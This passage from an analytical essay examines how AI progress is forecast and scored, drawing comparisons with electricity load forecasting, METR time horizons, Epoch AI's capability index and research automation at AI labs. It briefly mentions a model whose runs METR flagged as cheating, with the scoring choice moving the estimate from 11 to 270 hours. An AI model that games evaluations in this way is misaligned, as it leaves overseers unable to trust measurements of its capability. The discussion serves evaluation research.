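independent ones. For ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, that is 1.8. It would take 16 or 17 annual surveys to match 30 independent days.

Load forecasting teams also saw their errors within about a day and could correct the next forecast, while survey respondents waited a year. AI forecasters can shorten the wait by following the underlying measures. Thirteen models set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general capability between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. Forecasters can therefore revise a forecast several times a year, though each revision rests on one or two new data points.

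### Measures that wear out

A megawatt meant the same in 2021 as in 2012, but AI benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Some become uninformative sooner. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified reports that OpenAI gave up on the test in February because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the test programs that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A forecaster who predicted a 2027 score on it may correctly predict a number that is no longer very informative.

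METR's time horizon was meant to stay useful longer than percentage scores, because it measures difficulty in human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model six times on each of 228 tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the time a human expert needs. But this measure also has an upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder notes that only five of the tasks are that long. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs it had flagged as cheating.

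Adding new tasks lets a benchmark measure more capable models, but it can also change the estimates for earlier ones. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models and tasks were the same. A utility would not expect replacing its meters to raise its estimate of past growth in demand.

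METR changed the tasks again in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

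Missing data are another difference. A grid operator records load every hour. AI companies decide which tests to run and which scores to publish, and outside testers can't fill all the gaps. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not yet measured, and asked readers not to treat its results as a complete record. The 2025 survey's outcome for RE-Bench came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them, so the outcome depended partly on which models were tested.

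AI forecasts can also change what they predict, whereas a load forecast has little effect on how much electricity people use. AI companies read forecasts about AI and assign staff to work on the tests that people watch. Epoch AI mentions that some employees have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified. A forecast of dangerous progress might instead persuade companies or governments to slow down, which would make the forecast look wrong. It is unclear how strong either effect is, but a forecaster who scores badly after a slowdown may still have been well informed.

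### How to date a break

Whether AI progress has already had a structural break is a question about a slope, since capability measures nearly always rise. Epoch AI looked for one in its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the models that set a new record on release. Between December 2021 and December 2025 there were 17, out of 149 models.
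2. Choose a candidate date *T* and fit two straight lines that meet there: score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *T*). The growth rate is *b* before the joint and *b* + *c* after it.
3. Add up the squared distances between the records and the lines.
4. Repeat for 5,000 candidate dates and keep the one with the smallest total.

The best joint was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it.

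Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one straight line, so Epoch AI compared the two models using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters and give better models lower scores. The joined lines scored 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. They also scored lower in about 90% (AIC) and 80% (BIC) of 2,000 resampled datasets.

These estimates are uncertain, however, because they rest on only seventeen points. The 90% interval for the joint runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anything from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The comparison counts the date as one parameter, but searching thousands of dates gives the model more freedom to fit noise than one ordinary parameter would. Counting the date as two parameters would cut the model's lead on BIC from 3.4 points to 0.6. Epoch AI also left the first and last tenth of the dates out of the search, so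 the search could not have found a recent break.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI released the first of these on 12 September 2024, after the end of the interval. The mismatch may arise because the method requires the lines to meet. In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines that don't have to meet, and got 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. On the release date the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A method that allows only bends can therefore show a sudden jump in September as a bend in the spring.

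### Break or steady trend?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite on a finite date, to the early part of each series. It measured their errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated the procedure. The series were the index, METR's time horizon and two of Epoch AI's own measures, one for mathematics and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

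Three of the four series had sped up. For these, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models usually forecast best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. For the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained much for that setting. It also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break might not have shown up.

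The evidence for a steady trend is better than the headlines about acceleration suggest:

- METR's doubling time since 2019 is still 196 days after the change of tasks, and in its 2025 study a constant doubling time fitted much better than a curve heading for infinity.
- ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which he called somewhat faster but without any very large jump.
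- Since September 2024 a straight line has fitted the records on Epoch AI's index well, so a forecaster who accepts the 2024 break needs no second one.

The difficulty of the tasks may also explain part of the 2024 speed-up on METR's measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a slightly better model can cross that whole range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. METR's original estimates put the record at about 9 minutes in November 2023 and 30 minutes in October 2024, both within this range.

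The easy stretch can't explain the growth in 2025, because all of it was above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November, a doubling every 113 days. Errors in the human times don't seem to explain the trend either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

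So AI progress probably sped up around 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The date of the speed-up is uncertain by many months. The evidence is thin for work that needs judgement, and WeirdML shows that a break in one series needn't appear in another.

### A second break since October 2025?

The much earlier dates that forecasters published in November were based on METR's study of Anthropic. The study compares progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024, so its baseline is mostly the faster regime that began in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from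 all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Outsiders can't settle this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check on the whole industry. The record rose at 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to 7 October 2025, and at 18.2 points a year from then to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a new one. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, which matches METR's figure for all developers. But no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, and if the second period is extended to that date, its rate falls to 13.5 points a year and the acceleration almost disappears.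 Twelve weeks without a record is not unusual in this series. With so few data points, the choice of end date can determine whether an analyst finds a break.

### What the choice of trend does to a forecast

A forecaster at the start of 2026 could continue METR's time horizon from Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes on 24 November 2025, with the formula

horizon = 5.33 hours × 2^(days since then / doubling time).

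METR had published doubling times for three starting years. The table applies each one over 165 days, to 8 May 2026, and over 402 days, to the end of that year.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon on 8 May 2026 | Horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 10 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 13 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 19 hours | 122 hours |

The forecasts for the end of the year range from about half a working week to three weeks. They start from the same point and differ only in how much past data they use to estimate the growth rate.

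On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between the long trend and the recent one. The long trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She suspected that the recent trend was faster and raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. On 8 May, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The long trend had implied 10 hours by then, so the recent trend was closer, but METR's tasks can barely measure horizons this long.

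In January, the data did not show which trend was right. Mixing the trends, as Ziel mixed training windows, would have avoided relying on just one. But Ziel based his weights on 60 days of daily errors, and AI progress has no comparable record for setting them.

### Breaks that could come next

AI may take over more of AI research, judging by two companies' assessments of their own systems. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimates, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code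 that serves models to users.

Such changes probably have to be large before they show up in overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how large they must be to double its pace. Progress comes from both bigger training runs and better methods, so if the runs keep growing at their old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra guesses the required increase is now about tenfold, because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase.

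The estimate depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without any compute shortage rules out the strongest claims that compute will hold research back. A shortage could still slow research later, and he thinks a runaway acceleration is far from inevitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts more weight on METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight. Both readings fit the data so far, since a limit that companies haven't reached yet wouldn't show up in it.

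Nobody will announce the day research automation becomes a structural break. Anthropic has come closest by publishing a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's results as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. Forecasters can't use such a threshold as they used the date of the French lockdown, because specialists with inside access can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

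Limits on computing power would give more warning than a funding squeeze. Data centres take years to build and need grid connections, so the planners who handle connection requests can see part of the coming supply, although some projects are counted more than once. A funding squeeze might take months to affect the models, because companies would still have the capacity they had already paid for.

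Of the possible breaks in AI progress, only a deliberate slowdown is likely to have a known date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. If all progress stopped for 90 days, the time horizon at any later date would be half as long on the 89-day trend and about a quarter shorter on the 196-day trend. Epoch AI's index would be 3.5 points lower. Its 90% prediction range for the end of 2026 runs from 166 to 176, so a single pause could easily go unnoticed. In practice progress would not stop completely, so the effect would be smaller.

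### Looking for an Italy

French forecasters could use Italian data because Italy had gone through the same lockdown a week earlier. For research automation, the nearest equivalent to Italy is Anthropic, if METR is right that Anthropic sped up before its rivals did. Applying Anthropic's 1.9-fold change to the pre-October 2025 rate of 12.8 points a year would give about 24 points a year for the whole industry.

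That is a much weaker basis than the Italian data. French forecasters could see Italy's load hour by hour, whereas most of the evidence on Anthropic is secret. Some of Anthropic's gain may be an artefact of its low early scores, and its rivals would not repeat that part. OpenAI's own figures suggest it isn't far behind Anthropic, so forecasters may have little lead time left to use. As with Italy's changes, the borrowed rate would be useful only until each company's own results appear.

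AI progress accelerated first in mathematics and programming, so they could serve as forerunners for other kinds of work in the same way. The pattern would not transfer if the speed-up came from training on answers that a computer can check, which is Epoch AI's explanation. A deliberate slowdown has no obvious forerunner, so a forecaster would have to work from the text of the rule imposing it.

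## Scoring AI progress forecasts and deciding how far to trust them

The rules of a good energy forecasting competition apply to AI progress better than the adaptive methods do. The table presents these rules as a procedure for anyone who runs a survey or forecasting platform on AI progress, and its last column marks which parts are only inferences.

| Step | Finding behind it | Tested or inferred |
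|---|---|---|
| 1. Announce a proper score that fits the question | GEFCom2014 teams trained their models on the announced loss | Tested |
| 2. Score growing quantities on a log scale | Rankings of COVID forecasts changed on a log scale | Tested on epidemics, inferred for AI |
| 3. Split arrival dates into yearly yes-or-no questions | CRPS is a sum of Brier scores over thresholds | Inferred |
| 4. Reissue forecasts on fixed dates | All teams in the post-COVID competition updated daily | Updating tested, quarterly interval inferred |
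| 5. Compare with a long and a recent trend | Half of the post-COVID finishers lost to a simple benchmark | Benchmark tested, use of two inferred |
| 6. Fix periods and conditions beforehand | Selecting by outcome rewarded extreme forecasters | Tested in simulations |
| 7. Treat questions decided by one model release as one block | Load errors in neighbouring hours are alike | Inferred |
| 8. Publish the median and keep dissenters in | The tournament median beat typical individuals; the Saturday model helped in lockdown | Median tested, the rest inferred |

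### Matching the score to the question

Either the Brier or the log score works for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus prefers the log score because the site aims to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. It limits probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% to prevent infinite penalties. The Brier score is probably better for a survey with only ten questions, because it penalizes a single careless 99% forecast less if the forecast is wrong.

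Numerical forecasts can be scored with the pinball loss if respondents give a few quantiles, and with CRPS if they give a full distribution. Both penalize complete misses only mildly. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that CRPS stays finite even when a forecast gave no probability to what happened, and that whether this is a fault depends on the use. An agency preparing for a sudden jump in AI's hacking ability might well prefer the harsher log score.

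### Why growing quantities need a log scale

Suppose revenue quadruples in a year, from $10 billion to $40 billion. A forecaster who expected it to double is $20 billion too low, and one who expected it to grow eightfold is $40 billion too high. Both are off by one doubling, but the second error is twice as large in dollars. Ranking the two by dollar error therefore favours the lower forecast.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, made this argument for epidemics, which also grow exponentially. If the starting value is known, then

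|log(forecast) − log(outcome)| = *t* × |forecast growth rate − actual growth rate|,

where *t* is the time between forecast and outcome. Scoring on the log scale therefore scores the growth rate, which is what a trend forecaster is really trying to predict. It also stops the largest quantities from dominating an average.

To score forecasts on a log scale with the CRPS or pinball loss, the scorer has to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before applying the score. Taking the logarithm of the finished score instead makes it improper, and overconfident models did best under that method in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues. Differences between forecasters' log scores are the same on any scale.

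"Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales" compared scores on the log scale with scores on the original scale for seven models that forecast COVID cases and deaths in 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. The models' rankings on single forecasts mostly stayed the same, but their rankings on average scores changed considerably. The log scale penalized models more for missing the start of an upswing and less for overshooting after a peak. A forecast that combined the models ranked first on both scales.

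For AI, missing the start of an acceleration is probably the worse mistake, which favours the log scale. A planner who has to build power lines needs to know the error in megawatts, so organisers should report scores on both the log and original scales. Percentage scores on AI benchmarks need a different transformation because they can't pass 100%. One candidate is the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 96% to 98%. Like the log, it would keep the score proper, but nobody seems to have tried it on AI forecasts.

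### A worked example: revenue

The figures in this example and the next are invented. An AI company has annualised revenue of $10 billion on 1 January 2027, and a forecaster gives three quantiles for its annualised revenue at the end of the year. Revenue has doubled annually over the company's life but quadrupled in the latest year, so extrapolating the long trend gives $20 billion and extrapolating the recent one gives $40 billion. Each extrapolation gets a range from its central value divided by 1.6 to that value multiplied by 1.6, to represent the size of its past errors. Revenue turns out to be $29 billion.

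| | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | Average loss in $bn | Average loss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 15 | 24 | 48 | 1.93 | 0.101 |
| Long trend | 12.5 | 20 | 32 | 2.15 | 0.135 |
| Recent trend | 25 | 40 | 64 | 3.13 | 0.123 |

The forecaster's loss in dollars is (0.1 × 14 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 19) / 3 = 1.93. The last column repeats the calculation with base-2 logarithms, so the gap between 24 and 29, for instance, becomes 0.27 doublings.

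The better trend depends on whether errors are measured in dollars or doublings. The long trend did better in dollars because its central value was $9 billion too low, while the recent trend's was $11 billion too high. The recent trend was closer in doublings, missing by 0.46 compared with 0.54 for the long trend. The forecaster beat both on either scale, with a skill score against the better trend on each scale of 10% in dollars and 17% in doublings. One outcome is almost no evidence of whether that skill is real.

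### A worked example: an arrival date

On 1 January 2027, two forecasters state how likely it is that a certain AI capability will have arrived by the end of each year.

| By the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 3% |
| 2028 | 45% | 8% |
| 2029 | 65% | 15% |
| 2030 | 80% | 25% |
| 2031 | 90% | 35% |

At the end of 2028 the capability hasn't arrived, so two of the five questions have an answer. The early forecaster's Brier penalties add up to 0.20² + 0.45² ≈ 0.24, and the late forecaster's add up to 0.03² + 0.08² ≈ 0.01.

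The late forecaster is ahead, but the lead is small enough that the remaining years could reverse it. If the capability arrives in 2029, the five penalties will add up to 0.42 for the early forecaster and 1.71 for the late one. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, they will add up to 2.12 and 0.21. The early forecaster gave a 55% chance to two years passing without the capability, and the late forecaster gave 92%. Someone who trusted the two equally at the start would therefore now favour the late forecaster by about 63 to 37.

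The organiser must score each year's question at the end of that year, even if the answer is known sooner. Had the capability arrived in 2028, the answers for 2029, 2030 and 2031 would all have become "yes" at once. With immediate scoring, the organiser would score five questions after an early arrival but only two after two years without one, which would reward people who habitually predict early dates.

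### Reissuing on fixed dates

Electricity forecasters issue new forecasts every day, but people who forecast AI mostly publish when they have something new to say, so their records are uneven and hard to compare. Metaculus handles this by averaging each forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, so a forecast left unchanged for a month counts for that whole month. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research on forecasting tournaments for considering only accuracy and not how early a forecaster was right.

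A quarter seems a reasonable interval for AI, since it would usually bring one or two new records on Epoch AI's index.

Reissued forecasts can also be checked before the outcome is known. A forecaster who uses information well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks named forecasters who have published at least two dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), reports long runs of revisions in one direction. People moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, everyone but Todd moved them later or left them unchanged, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Forecasters read the same news, so a run across many people in one year may reflect a single surprise. A long run by one person over several years would be more worrying.

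It is better to follow the probability of arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, than the median date, because the median drifts later even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The early forecaster's median is around the end of March 2029. After two years without the event, the same probabilities imply a median of mid-2030.

Asking the same people again is also important. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for AGI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in 2018 to 2047 in 2023, but leaves open whether the researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

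### Benchmarks, conditions and blocks

The two extrapolations should use public data and a formula that the organiser publishes in advance. Both need ranges, because a benchmark without them is too easy to beat, as the one in GEFCom2014 was. For an arrival date, the organiser works out when each trend reaches the level that defines the event. Bosse and colleagues point out that skill scores, which divide by a benchmark's average score, are strictly improper, although they are common and mostly harmless. The organiser can easily publish the plain scores next to them.

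The rules for a forecasting question should name the source that will determine the outcome and the version of the test, and say what happens if a company or the test's maintainers change the test. Many forecasts also apply only under a condition, such as no deliberate slowdown. Unless the forecaster defines a slowdown beforehand, they can excuse any miss by saying one occurred.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as causal claims. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of COVID deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths given a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when deaths are high. Similarly, governments would be most likely to restrict AI if progress were alarmingly fast, so a forecast of faster progress under restrictions doesn't mean the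 forecaster thinks restrictions speed it up.

When organisers compare two forecasters, they should group the questions by the model release that decided them. Twelve questions decided by four releases make four blocks. If the forecasters were equally good, one of them would still do better in all four blocks one time in eight, which is too often for that result to count as evidence. With six blocks, the chance would fall to 3%. At one or two big releases a quarter, collecting six blocks would take about a year, and mixed results would require more blocks and a longer wait. In the competitions that Witkowski et al. (2021) design to reward honest forecasts, choosing the best forecaster likewise becomes more reliable as the number of events grows.

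### Keeping the dissenters

In the French lockdown study, the Saturday model helped because it entered a weighted average, whereas one extreme forecast among twelve has almost no effect on a median. The tournament evidence favours the median, so organisers should publish it, but they should also show the dissenting forecasts.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) pools expert forecasts by fitting a distribution to each expert's quantiles and mixing the distributions. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The middle half of a typical expert's own distribution ran from 9% to 28%, while the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7% to 35%. Across all such questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%.

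Murphy and colleagues caution that pooling forecasts isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine them, since mixing well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. Before a structural break, though, a range that looks too wide may be about right. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

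### What platforms and surveys do now

| | Metaculus | Expert panel | Annual AI survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Probability or full distribution | Probability, or usually 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles | Median, with an optional 80% range |
| Comparison | Flat distribution; other forecasters | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Value at the time of the forecast |
| Updates | At any time, and every day counts | New questions about monthly, with some repeats | Once a year |
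| Combination | Median that favours recent forecasts | Median and pooled distribution | Median of the medians |

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the most developed system of the three. It treats questions that resolve early much as the worked example does. If a question about a Moon landing before 2030 resolves in 2027, forecasters score zero for the remaining time, because otherwise they would benefit from forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later. In tournaments, Metaculus also reduces the weight of highly correlated questions.

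The main weakness of Metaculus's scoring for AI questions is the benchmark. The baseline score compares a forecaster with a flat distribution over the range the question allows, which Metaculus itself calls pretty easy to beat. When a quantity doubles every few months, anyone who continues the trend will do well against that baseline. The peer score compares forecasters with each other, which is a harder test, but if they all underestimate progress, it rewards whoever underestimates it least. Entering a trend extrapolation as an ordinary participant would show how much the human forecasters improve on the trend.

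Metaculus scores a question about when an event will happen once the event occurs or the question's date range ends, so a forecaster can wait many years for a score. Questions that resolve each year would provide scores in the meantime.

The expert panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and offers prizes for accuracy. Its quartiles give little information about the tails. Half of all outcomes should fall outside the range between the 25% and 75% quantiles, so one outside it isn't surprising, and the panel's forecasts don't show whether anyone had considered an extreme outcome. Adding 5% and 95% quantiles would help but would make the survey longer.

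The survey's main limit is that it runs only once a year, but its organisers handled one conflict of interest well. The person who decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method also made forecasts, but kept their own name off the leaderboard.

### What a good short-run record supports

A person who has forecast next year's test scores well deserves some trust about the year after. The persuasion tournament gives little reason to extend that trust to the end of the century, since forecasters' accuracy had a near-zero correlation with their views on long-run risk. But this doesn't show that skill is useless at long range, because the tournament had only 38 questions. With so few, luck must have had a large effect on individual rankings, and a real link between accuracy and long-run views could have been too weak to detect.

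More results will come in 2030, but some will provide little evidence about which group forecasts better. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%).

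The AI Futures Project writes that the world is "naively" on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, because respondents to the 2025 survey were about right on test scores and their median date for such intelligence was 2030. This inference also assumes that scores like these lead to human-level machines on that schedule, which is a separate forecast that nobody has scored.

A structural break makes even the short-run record less reliable, because it can reverse a ranking, as the lockdown did for the competition winners' load models. The forecasters who best extrapolated the 2025 trend may not be the best at recognising when it ends. A record that includes a break, with errors listed separately for the months after it, is more useful than a longer record from a stable period.

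### Scoring questions that can't resolve soon

Reciprocal scoring is the best-developed attempt to reward accuracy without waiting for the outcome. Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Since forecasters don't know what the other team will predict, the easiest way to match a team of careful people is to work out the right answer.

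Their model gives a forecaster who submits *f* the payoff

−*α* × (*f* − truth)² − *π* × (*f* − average of the others)² − cost of effort,

where *α* is how much the forecaster cares about being right and *π* is the size of the prize. The best *f* is a weighted average of what they think is true and what they think others will say. If everybody's information is unbiased, both are equal to their own best estimate, so honesty pays and a larger prize buys more effort.

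Group members could also coordinate on a lazy answer. If all three guess that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, their answers match perfectly and they collect the prize. Karger and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the group has even one member whom the others know to be diligent and all three expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

In June 2021, they tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. The 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group expected prizes for accuracy, a second for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that the prizes were random. The errors of the first two groups' median forecasts were statistically indistinguishable (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better, *p* = 0.40), and both groups beat the third (−0.34).

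Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (*p* = 0.03) on a second measure, which added up the squared distances of all five quantiles from the outcome. That measure is hard to interpret because a forecaster would do best on it by submitting the same number five times, so it penalizes honest ranges.

The test also leaves out the hardest part of long-range forecasting. The superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing for accuracy on outcomes four weeks away. When the question is about 2100, the target can't be checked against outcomes in that way.

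The second study came closer. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters each estimated the effects of 13 policies on US COVID deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly without communicating (a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020), and later research supports several of the rankings. But both teams underestimated total deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, compared with an actual figure of just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but that year's toll had passed 316,000 by the end of September.

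This is the most serious objection, and it applies especially to AI forecasts. Under reciprocal scoring, a superforecaster who in 2022 saw a 50% chance of an AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 would have earned more by submitting the group's 2%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to address a related worry, that forecasters will ignore private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that others might find, but a dissenter usually has the same facts and interprets them differently.

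Karger and colleagues also suggest judging forecasters' reasoning separately to discourage laziness, and keeping teams anonymous to prevent collusion. Seven of the 19 volunteers who answered their follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

For questions with no objective answer, the expert panel uses a related method, asking what share of panellists will say in 2030 that progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the panel's report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that the two are different. For example, if a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, the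 expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute corrected the wording. It defended the question, arguing that someone can score it in 2030 and that a panel's judgement is more reliable than any single member's. Panellists voting in 2030 will also have seen what happened, so their votes are a better target than other people's forecasts made today. titotal agrees that scoreable questions are useful but proposes also asking for the plain probability, which would add one line to the survey.

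METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) relies even less on observable outcomes. Because no benchmark faithfully compares the economic value of different models, the survey defines its questions by what a hypothetical panel of experts would conclude. This gives forecasters a shared definition, but no one can score their forecasts until someone convenes the panel.

### Should anyone score long-range AI forecasts like the weather?

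*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. It proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements about distant scenarios, the quality of explanations and the value of different precautions.

The argument for scoring forecasts by agreement is strong for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the outcome. It is weaker for most forecasts of AI progress. Someone who expects AI to outperform professionals in 2035 must also have expectations for 2027 and 2028, and if they give yearly probabilities, those early years can be scored with the same rules as a weather forecast. Agreement scores are a reasonable addition if organisers report them separately, so that readers don't mistake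 consensus for accuracy.

Some readers give little weight to any forecast without a score, which filters out a lot of confident talk. But grid planners deciding on power lines for the 2030s have to assume something about AI, and if they ignore every unscored forecast, they usually end up assuming that present trends continue. That assumption is also a long-range forecast, and it has no better record that far ahead.

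A more useful test is whether an unscored forecast makes claims that can be checked soon. *AI 2027* gave dated figures for test scores and revenue, and within a year outsiders could see which parts were running late. A forecast that gives only a date in the 2040s has no early claims to check, so readers can only judge the argument behind it, even if the forecaster has a good record on one-year-ahead forecasts.
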